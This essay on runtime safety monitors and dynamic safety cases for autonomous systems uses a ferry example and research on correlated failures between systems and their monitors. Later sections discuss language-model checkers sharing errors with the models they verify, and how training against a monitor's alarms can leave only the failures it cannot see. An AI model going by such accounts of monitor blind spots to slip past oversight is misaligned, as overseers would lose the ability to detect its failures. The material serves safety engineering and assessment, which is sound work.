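An impact assessment may take days, while some failures develop in seconds. Rushby proposes that software do part of the certification while the system is running, in addition to testing before release. He thinks this testing has become good enough that accidents seldom happen in circumstances the designers anticipated, so monitors are most useful in unanticipated circumstances.

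He writes a safety argument as a logical statement:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

A safety proof shows that design S satisfies requirement R if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Software can check some of these assumptions during operation. Suppose engineers have proved that a ferry can always stop in time for a canoe, provided that no canoe travels faster than 11 knots. A monitor could track the canoes and raise an alarm if one reached 12 knots. The alarm would mean that the proof no longer covered the situation, not that a collision was imminent, since the canoe might be heading away from the ferry.

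Monitors cannot check some other assumptions. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements after the unit that measured its motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty. To check that assumption, a monitor would have had to recognise a faulty accelerometer. Rushby points out that fault-tolerant systems would be easy to build if engineers could always recognise faults. For such cases, he suggests recording how the software behaves during thorough testing and flagging any departure from that behaviour in service. A departure may result from an error or just an untested situation, so logging it may be wiser than intervening.

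Monitors can also check safety requirements directly, but the choice of requirements matters. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power because some of its fuel tanks had run empty, although others held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and both had faults. The aircraft relied on the healthier one, but its correct commands never reached the pumps. Rushby argues that checking the computers against their own detailed requirements would have revealed nothing, because those requirements were the source of the problem. A broader rule, such as requiring the pumps to run at least once an hour, could have exposed it. The rule needs a time limit because a monitor can never detect a breach of a rule that the pumps must run eventually.

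Rushby therefore recommends taking the conditions to monitor from the safety case, where engineers have already set out what keeps the whole system safe. Existing tools could generate the monitors automatically from formal statements of those conditions. He built no system to test this proposal. He expects the certifying authority or a delegated third party to evaluate the argument, but he does not say who would run the monitors.

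### Arguments that respond to data

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed keeping the safety case up to date during operation, and used an example from aviation to motivate the idea. Habli's slides based on that paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, present the work as a cycle. Engineers identify the main sources of doubt in the argument and choose measurable variables for each. They monitor those variables, analyse how the data affect confidence in the related claims, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. The data come from operations, maintenance and incident reports, so the operator would presumably do much of the monitoring.

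Habli gives two sample rules for an automatic response. One removes the branches of the argument that depend on an assumed traffic density if traffic becomes denser than that. The other creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, and only this rule ensures that a person looks at the problem.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, are wary of changing the safety argument often. They reason that if engineers have to rewrite it after the system enters service, it was invalid from the beginning. Instead, their software can change the colour of a claim to green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty, or red for little or no confidence. They illustrate this with aircraft that taxi and land using cameras, and connect the display to simulations.

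A claim's colour depends partly on the rule for passing colours up the argument. Suppose the claim that the ferry detects small craft rests on two subclaims, one about canoes and one about kayaks, and only the kayak subclaim turns red. The main claim also turns red under the strict rule that Denney and colleagues describe, but not under their permissive rule, because the canoe subclaim is still green.

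A red claim does not show how much more dangerous the system has become, which Denney and Pai try to calculate. They start with an indicator, which consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure. For the ferry, the metric could be the number of missed craft, the threshold 11 and the exposure 1,000 encounters. They then connect the indicators to a model that contains a possible accident, its causes and the barriers that should prevent it.

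Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. One barrier switches off the neural network when its estimates of position go wrong. In their invented data, this barrier works in 24 of 32 tests, so the first estimate of its reliability is 24/32, or 75%. Once the aircraft is in service, the operator makes the barrier act later so that the runway can handle more traffic. The barrier then fails four times in ten taxi operations. Denney and Pai revise the estimate with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities as data arrive. In this case the rule amounts to adding the new successes and trials to the old ones:

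(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 71%

Putting this figure into the accident model, along with a higher estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings, raises the chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in every 100,000 taxi operations. That is about 1.5 times the approved risk, although the aircraft stays in the same broad risk category. When the operator then also lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline and brake later, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000. This is 15 times the approved risk and above the acceptable limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

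The method thus detects drift that an accident count would miss. However, the sum combines all 42 trials as if they tested the same barrier, although the operator changed the barrier after the first 32. The ten newer trials alone suggest a reliability of 60%, and including the older ones raises the estimate to 71%. The ferry's maker would make the same mistake if it updated the software and kept counting the old version's results.

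Denney and Pai have implemented a preliminary version of their method in AdvoCATE, a tool for building safety cases. It imports data from simulations or sensors, recalculates the indicators and shows in green or red whether each has met its condition. They leave open who should do the measuring, and say any real deployment would have to fit with existing safety management systems. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the safety case to the ground control system that people already use to monitor and operate remote vehicles, so the operator would do the monitoring.

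Aviation has long used safety performance indicators. UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' 2020 standard for evaluating autonomous products, suggests monitoring them during operation. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a software tool that applies the idea to self-driving vehicles. The tool continuously calculates the indicators from databases, issue trackers and test tools, and uses them to check whether the claims in a safety case are still valid. Its users are the teams that build the vehicles, so the developer would control both the argument and the monitoring. The paper is a product description, so it is not evidence of how well the indicators warn of accidents.

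### Tools that recheck the evidence

Wei and colleagues automate more of the connection between a safety case and the engineering files behind it. Their method, ACCESS, has seven steps. Engineers plan the safety case alongside the first specification, create it from the system's architecture, refine it as they analyse each subsystem, check the design models, and evaluate the case again with the finished system. In the last two steps, they connect parts of the case to live data, and software re-evaluates those parts during operation.

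In the accompanying tool, a piece of evidence can include a link to a file and a short program that returns true or false. One such program reads a spreadsheet of component failure rates and checks that a measure of the hardware's protection against single faults exceeds 90%. If an engineer chooses a worse component and the figure falls below 90%, the tool marks the evidence as failed. For other evidence, the tool uses a proof checker to confirm that the controller cannot get stuck.

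The main example is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. When its safety controller detects a fixed obstacle nearby, it must command the autopilot to slow to 0.1 metres per second. The claim that it does so depends on working sensors, so the tool checks every 50 milliseconds whether the obstacle readings are within their valid ranges. If they are not, that part of the safety case becomes invalid. The tool never takes control, but the vehicle can use the result to stop.

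The check is much weaker than the claim it supports. It would catch an impossible reading, but it would pass a sensor that reported a nearby wall as distant. It would also pass a sensor that had never reported anything, because the stored readings start at zero and zero is within every range.

Wei and colleagues want one team to model the controller's behaviour, another to verify the model, and an independent party to evaluate the safety case. They do not ask for the same separation in the runtime monitoring, which uses the developers' own tool and reports to the vehicle.

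Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. They illustrate it with a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. The robot must slow down at a warning level and halt at a critical one. They checked mathematical models of the robot with two programs, one of them PRISM, which calculates probabilities. They also wrote a plugin that reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of required properties, then rebuilds the corresponding part of the safety argument from the results.

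The results still depend on the numbers in the model. In the model, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, or about 4% over a four-move route. If the true chance were 2%, the risk over the route would be nearly 8%, but rerunning PRISM with the old number would still give about 4%. In the planned operating phase, monitors would check the design's assumptions against data from the robot. Other monitors would track a confidence score for each claim and reopen the claim for review if its score fell below a limit such as 95%. After a change to the robot, engineers would work out which claims needed new evidence and rank them by cost and importance to safety.

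So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase. Engineers still have to insert the links to future monitors by hand, and the framework does not specify who would run those monitors.

### Dangers that nobody specified

A common objection to all these methods is that a monitor checks only what someone has specified. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy examine every claim in the safety case, but if the case omits a hazard, there is no claim about it to examine. Engineers may also specify the wrong condition. In 1997, software on an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered a roll of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset the displays. As Rushby recounts, the roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from it.

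Habli replies that accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find, hard to analyse or a low priority for somebody. Monitoring can help people find and analyse it, but managers still have to give it priority. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy provide two partial remedies. They include incident reports among their monitors, and a person writing a report can describe something that no sensor was designed to detect. They also expect engineers to review the safety case periodically and add monitors.

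Denney and colleagues use an accident model that predicts how often a bad outcome should follow from its known causes. If the outcome becomes more common even though the causes remain as rare as expected and the barriers work as well as expected, engineers know that they have overlooked something, though not yet what. On the ferry, this would happen if near misses with canoes doubled while detection, steering and braking all met their targets. The check needs enough bad outcomes to estimate their rate, so it suits near misses better than deaths.

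### Who rereads the argument?

People have less reason to read a safety case that updates itself. Habli quotes the inquiry into an RAF Nimrod accident, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". A screen full of green boxes could encourage the same culture. For example, suppose an engineer weakened a property so that the inspection robot only had to slow down at the critical radiation level. When the engineer saved the file, the plugin would produce an argument that the robot satisfied the weaker property.

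Abeywickrama and colleagues would use automation only for low-impact claims and leave high-stakes claims to people. This saves effort where mistakes matter least, but someone has to sort the claims first, and a minor claim may turn out to support a major one. Denney and colleagues' caution about rewriting arguments suggests a simpler division, in which software may change a claim's status but only a person may reword or remove the claim. An assessor could then compare the current argument with the approved one and see who had changed it.

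### How much have the demonstrations shown?

The demonstrations are small. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy did not test their monitors on a working vehicle, and Denney and Pai used made-up numbers. ACCESS is the most complete of these methods, but Wei and colleagues give conflicting accounts of its trials. They used simulated operating data in their case study because the underwater vehicle was not ready for trials, but they say in their evaluation that they deployed both this vehicle and a search-and-rescue robot in a realistic environment. They do not report that the runtime checks caught a fault in either system.

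The experiment measured how long the engineering took. Three engineers worked on the same two subsystems, each using a different method. For one subsystem, a power supply, the engineer working by hand took 505 minutes and could not do the two runtime steps. The engineer with general modelling tools completed all seven steps in 262 minutes, and the one with the ACCESS tool took 87 minutes. With only one engineer per method, some of the difference may reflect the engineers rather than the methods. The experiment also did not test whether the safety case produced faster was better at revealing danger.

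Safety cases in general have rested on similar grounds. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified them with explicit theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. The small examples are defensible because researchers have to show that a method is workable before anyone will try it on a real fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy plan to have independent engineers carry out case studies and to observe their monitors in operation.

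A tougher test would use a system with a known history of incidents. Engineers who had not seen that history would derive monitors from the system's original safety case, and researchers would then count how many incidents the monitors would have caught. Rushby does something similar informally with aircraft incidents, but he proposed the hourly check on the fuel pumps in response to the A340's empty tanks.

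## Can a monitor fail together with the system it watches?

A safety case can help engineers decide what a monitor should check, but the monitor is useful only if it still works when the ferry's software fails. Suppose a classification society builds a monitor with its own staff, money and tools, making it independent in all three of IEEE's senses. At dusk, the ferry's software and the monitor could still both mistake the same kayak for a log, even if nobody at the maker influenced the society, because both rely on cameras and a low, dark kayak is hard to see in that light.

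Statisticians use "independent" in a narrower sense than IEEE does. Two events are statistically independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The ferry's monitor would meet this definition only if it spotted the kayaks that the ferry's software misses as reliably as it spots kayaks in general, and separate staff and budgets cannot guarantee that.

A common-cause failure occurs when two supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. The reason may be physical, such as salt on a lens that serves both programs or a power cut that stops both computers. It may also be a mistake in people's thinking. If the ferry's requirements leave out paddleboards, two teams working from them may both build programs that ignore paddleboards.

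### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the ferry's software fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the misses are independent of whatever caused the failure, the rate of undetected failures is:

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Now suppose the monitor is blind to 10% of the failures because it shares a weakness with the software, and misses 1% of the rest:

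10⁻⁵ × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The rate is about eleven times higher in the second case. A fleet of 100 ferries that each run 5,000 hours a year would suffer an undetected dangerous failure about once every 22 months, instead of about once every 20 years.

Cutting the monitor's miss rate outside the blind spot from 1% to 0.1% would lower the rate of undetected failures only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, because nearly all of them come from the blind spot. Halving the blind spot instead would lower the rate to 6 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers can easily overlook the blind spot, since a monitor tested only on failures outside it would still catch 99% of those failures.

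A shared blind spot weakens evidence in a similar way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ferry designs have a dangerous defect, so any one design has a 10% chance of being defective. A check passes every sound design and 20% of the defective ones. Clean reports then go to 900 sound designs and 20 defective ones, so the chance that a design with a clean report is defective falls to 20/920, or 2.2%.

A second, independent check would pass 20% of the remaining 20 defective designs, which is four. The chance that a design passing both checks is defective would then be 4/904, or 0.4%. But if the second check has the same blind spots as the first, it passes all 20, the chance stays at 2.2%, and the second clean report adds no evidence. If the blind spots partly overlap and the second check catches half of the 20, the chance falls to 1.1%.

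### Programs written apart that failed together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and letting the majority decide the output. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that the versions failed independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

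Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

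Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a reanalysis of the data on the blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The student with the most professional experience of similar work made several of the same mistakes as others.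 The experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. However, the researchers did not think the specification had caused the shared faults, because they had removed ambiguities from it after an earlier study.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs contained the same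 geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped in both experiments. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, reports that groups of three student programs using majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In the repeat by Ron and colleagues, voting cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. A second program is therefore worth having, but multiplying the two programs' failure rates does not give a valid measure of its benefit.

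### Some situations are hard for everyone

A year before the students' results appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why separation is not enough. They give each input a difficulty, θ, which is the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. On any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs meet in use, this becomes:

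P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Engineers get the squared average when they multiply the two failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs across inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

On the ferry, suppose that 99% of encounters with kayaks happen in good light, when no program misses any, and 1% happen at dusk, when every program misses half. Each program then misses one kayak in 200 overall. Two programs both miss a quarter of the kayaks at dusk, which is one encounter in 400 overall. Multiplying their individual miss rates would give one in 40,000. The true rate is a hundred times that estimate, even though the two programs share no code, data or staff and their misses at dusk are independent of each other.

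An assessor needs to know how often a monitor misses the objects that the system has missed, because the monitor's overall miss rate can mislead. In the same example, the monitor misses only 0.5% of all kayaks, but it misses 50% of the kayaks that the ferry's software has missed, because all of those appear at dusk.

The model explains why programs fail together but does not predict how often a particular pair will. As the review points out, measuring θ for one input would take many independently written programs, which no real project has.

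Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people develop by different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = (average θ₁) × (average θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if those inputs tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the society's monitor uses radar instead of a camera. Dusk does not affect the radar, but the monitor misses half of the kayaks in the 1% of encounters that happen among steep waves. Each program still misses one kayak in 200. If dusk and steep waves never coincide, the two programs never miss the same kayak, which is better than if their failures were independent.

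Littlewood and Miller present this only as a theoretical possibility. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for redundant hardware that works in varying conditions. In both cases the benefit comes from deliberately choosing methods with different weaknesses, since two teams that are free to choose may both choose the same method, such as cameras.

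### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

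Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple backup system "possibly perfect". A perfect system would never fail in a way that matters, however long it ran. Assessors cannot be certain that the backup is perfect, so they state a probability that it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Under that assumption, both fail on any given occasion only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.

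Perfection is a permanent property of the backup and does not vary from one occasion to the next. Learning that the backup is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether the main system will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

Multiplying the ordinary failure rates of a system and its monitor does not give the chance that both fail together. If one camera program misses a kayak, the light is probably bad, which makes a miss by the other program more likely.

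Some causes can still defeat both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for these and suggest 10⁻⁵, borrowing a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the total is:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

If engineers reduced each system's failure probability to 10⁻⁴, the product would shrink to 10⁻⁸, but the total probability of both failing together would remain just above 10⁻⁵ because of common causes. Beyond a certain point, only work on those causes can justify a stronger claim.

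For a monitor of a continuously running system, the shared term covers mechanisms that both use, such as sensors. Suppose the ferry's software fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The product is 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if a tenth of the dangerous failures begin in a camera that both programs use, the shared term is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the product. Littlewood and Rushby expect that good design can make this term small, though an assessor would have to check that for each ferry.

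A claim that a monitor is perfect means only that it correctly applies the condition it was built to check. The monitor that blanked the pilots' displays on the American Airlines A300 did exactly what its designers had specified, but they had chosen a poor sign of a fault. The claim also can't be made for a neural network that recognises kayaks, since everyone expects it to miss some. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the theory to a "quasi-perfect" system, whose remaining faults would almost never cause a failure. A detector that misses one kayak in 200 falls far short of that standard too.

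Designers can also undermine a monitor's independence by making the delivery of its alarms depend on the system it watches. The Airbus A340 that lost engine power on its way to London had a separate device that measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby recount that the aircraft's warning computer ignored this alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and the warning computer still counted one of them as working. They suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. A ferry maker would repeat the mistake if it required the navigation software to confirm each of the monitor's alarms before sending them ashore.

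The designers' worry about false alarms was reasonable. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a monitor can cause serious harm by intervening needlessly, the probability that it has a flaw that could make it do so may have to be as low as one in a million. A probability of about one in 1,000 could be enough if thorough testing showed that even a flawed monitor would rarely intervene needlessly.

### When a better system makes its monitor worse

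Engineers sometimes assume that a monitor resolves the same share of dangerous situations whatever software it watches. After a software update, they would then need to measure only how often the new version gets into danger. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this assumption on a simulated car.

A neural network drove the car. The monitor used no machine learning and relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, while the network used other sensors. The monitor tracked objects ahead, calculated the braking distance and braked in an emergency. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations. In each scenario, the car drove until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed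 each crash with the monitor's emergency braking switched on for the last two seconds to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

The network drove more safely after the fifth stage than after the second, but the monitor prevented a smaller share of its crashes:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Share of crashes prevented, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
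|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the network's improved driving made the car as a whole less safe. Training had taught the network to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. Engineers who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes as at stage 2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, but the actual average was 0.174.

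The simulated car was far worse than anything a company would put on the road, and all five versions came from a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues therefore claim only that such reversals can happen and do not estimate how often they do. The monitor also made every version safer, though the experiment left out crashes that false alarms might cause.

This result is a problem for a ferry whose software changes every week, because last year's trials may overstate the monitor's effectiveness for this week's version, even if nobody has changed the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues want engineers to assess the software and monitor together after every change, though they accept that this is much more work.

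They also ask, without answering, whether the problem would get worse if developers used a monitor's alarms to train the system. A ferry maker would have good reason to do this, because each alarm identifies a mistake worth fixing. But if the maker removed every kind of mistake the monitor can detect, only the ones it cannot detect would remain. The alarms would stop, and an assessor could not tell from that record whether the ferry had become safe.

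### Monitors that learn

A monitor that is a neural network can fail together with the system it watches if the two share a camera, training data or a base model. If both programs use one camera, a smear that hides a kayak from one hides it from the other, even if their makers trained them separately. If both makers trained on an image library with few pictures of kayaks at dusk, both programs will probably be poor at recognising them. Developers also often start from a base model, a large network that another company has already trained, and adapt it to their own task, so two products with different brand names may have inherited the same weaknesses.

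Recent measurements of shared errors come mainly from language models, whose answers researchers can easily mark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines three collections of models, the largest with 349. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and did so more often if they shared a developer or underlying design, or if both were more accurate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so an assessor who relied on public information would have counted them as independent.

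*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar designs and methods of final training contribute to this. But these correlations exaggerate how far the models share flaws, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

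Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They tested 15 models from five families, mostly by training small programs to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of program, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models together still accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, mixed pairs accepted slightly more false statements together than same-family pairs did. The researchers conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family. This fits Sion and April's experiment,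 in which a verifier from another company caught fewer faults than a fresh copy of the builder's own model.

That conclusion may not apply to a good kayak detector. If two models jointly accept 9% of false statements, each must accept at least 9%, and with error rates that high, many overlaps happen by chance. If the ferry's software and its monitor each missed only 1% of kayaks, and their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.36, both would miss 0.37%, and with a correlation of 0.26, they would miss 0.27%. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the correlation, so reducing it from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents more than a quarter of them.

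Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show both models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Among the language models' written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. An assessor could search the ferry's logs in a similar way. If both programs call an object a canoe and a few seconds later both call it a log, both have been wrong at least once. But the method would not reveal a kayak that both programs consistently called a log.

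Adding more monitors of the same type has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models, judging other models' output, provided only about as much independent information as two votes. All these studies concern text, so they do not show how much the errors of two kayak detectors would overlap. An assessor would have to test that pair in conditions likely to be hard for both.

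### Reducing the overlap

A second camera helps the ferry when salt covers the first lens, but not at dusk, when both cameras lack light. Radar or lidar would remove the dependence on daylight because they work on different physical principles. Other industries have long combined different kinds of measurement. According to Littlewood and Rushby, nuclear plants commonly have protection systems that respond separately to temperature, pressure and flow, and the review cites aircraft with several instruments that estimate speed or altitude in different ways.

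Different sensors can still depend on the same power supply, network or processing software. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from data on the angle at which air met the wings. Airbus uses separately developed programs in parts of its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby know of no critical failure in those parts, but this algorithm had no separately developed alternative. Some objects are also hard for every sensor to detect, such as a kayak sitting low behind a wave.

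A monitor with simpler logic can share fewer mistakes with the system. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby proposes turning the rules of safe flying or driving into conditions that small monitors check. He argues that checking is much easier than doing, since a self-driving car has to find its lane, but its monitor only has to make sure nothing is in the way. He thinks such monitors would surely have prevented several fatal crashes, including one in which an Uber test car failed to detect a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. He had not built the monitors, however, and calls for practical research.

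On the ferry, a simple monitor could require a minimum distance from every floating object. It would not need to tell canoes from logs, but it would also raise alarms for logs that the ferry could safely run over. Rushby considers false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance. He suggests that a monitor might use the system's own sensors and interpret them with simpler software, but leaves open whether that is independent enough. Such a monitor could catch the ferry's software mistaking a visible kayak for a log, but not a kayak missing from the camera's picture. The simulated car's monitor had both simple logic and its own sensor, and it still became less effective as the driver improved.

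Training the monitor on separate data protects against gaps and wrong labels in the maker's collection, but only if the classification society seeks out different boats, seasons and weather. If it collected its pictures on the same route in the same summer, neither its monitor nor the ferry's software would be trained for winter conditions.

Separation can make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. According to the review, Boeing decided against separately developed software for its 777 because the plan would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against such mistakes. The society's staff might likewise need to discuss with the maker what the ferry must avoid, including paddleboards, while keeping their own designs and data separate.

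Knight and Leveson observe that hardware engineers look for ways two designs could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. An assessor could do the same for the ferry by listing everything the software and the monitor share, from the power supply to the definition of a small craft, and asking how a fault in each would affect both.

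Such a list may be incomplete, and testing cannot fully make up for that. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. An assessor therefore has to allow for common causes that nobody has found. If the evidence cannot rule out that the monitor is unable to detect a tenth of the ferry's dangerous failures, the safety case should claim about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ undetected failures an hour instead of 10⁻⁷.

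## How much can a monitor's record prove?

Suppose the ferry's monitor has run for 10,000 hours without recording a dangerous failure. The ferry may have been safe, or it may have failed several times while the monitor missed the failures. To work out how high the ferry's failure rate could be despite this record, an assessor needs to know the monitor's detection probability, which is the chance that it reports a defect that is present.

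### Trials with known defects

Engineers can measure a monitor's detection probability by testing it on known defects. The aircraft industry tests its crack inspectors this way. An organiser makes cracks in some metal specimens, mixes them with sound ones, gives them all to an inspector who does not know which are which, and counts how many cracks the inspector finds.

A classification society could run a similar blind trial by sending canoes across the ferry's path at times that the monitor's builders do not know. The trial would also need floating logs and empty water, because a monitor that sounded its alarm all day would detect every canoe. Secrecy matters because builders who have seen the test recordings can adjust the program until it passes, even though the program itself does not try harder during a test the way a human inspector might.

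Fault injection tests the monitor on failures inside the ferry. Engineers deliberately freeze a position reading, delay a message, corrupt a camera image or switch off a computer, then record whether the monitor reports the problem and how quickly. They can do most of this in simulation or at the quayside, so they don't have to wait years for a rare fault to occur.

Now suppose the monitor detects all 29 canoes in a blind trial. If its detection probability were 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be:

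0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The chance would be smaller still for a worse monitor. A monitor that detects 90% of canoes or fewer would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so engineers say that 29 detections in 29 trials support a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight trials would fall just short, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. Stronger claims take many more trials:

| Detection probability to support | Trials if the monitor misses none | Trials if it misses one |
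|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even a good monitor can easily fail a trial that requires a perfect score. One that detects 95% of canoes has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. The organiser can allow a miss by running a longer trial, but has to decide this before the trial starts. A monitor that detects 90% of canoes would have about a 21% chance of passing the 29-canoe trial at least once if its maker could try up to five times. An assessor therefore needs the results of every trial, including the failed ones.

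The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty-nine video frames of one canoe amount to little more than one trial, because whatever makes the canoe easy to see in the first frame probably does so in the rest. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to draw cautious conclusions when test results depend on one another.

Planted defects may be easier to detect than real ones. The organiser's canoes will be upright, intact and out in weather that is safe for their crews, while the canoe that the ferry one day hits may be half full of water, in glare and behind a wave. The organiser can also plant only the kinds of defect that somebody has thought of, and may overlook the same kinds as the monitor's builders. The difference is greater still because the maker has already fixed the obvious faults in the ferry's software, so those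 that remain are the ones that earlier checks missed.

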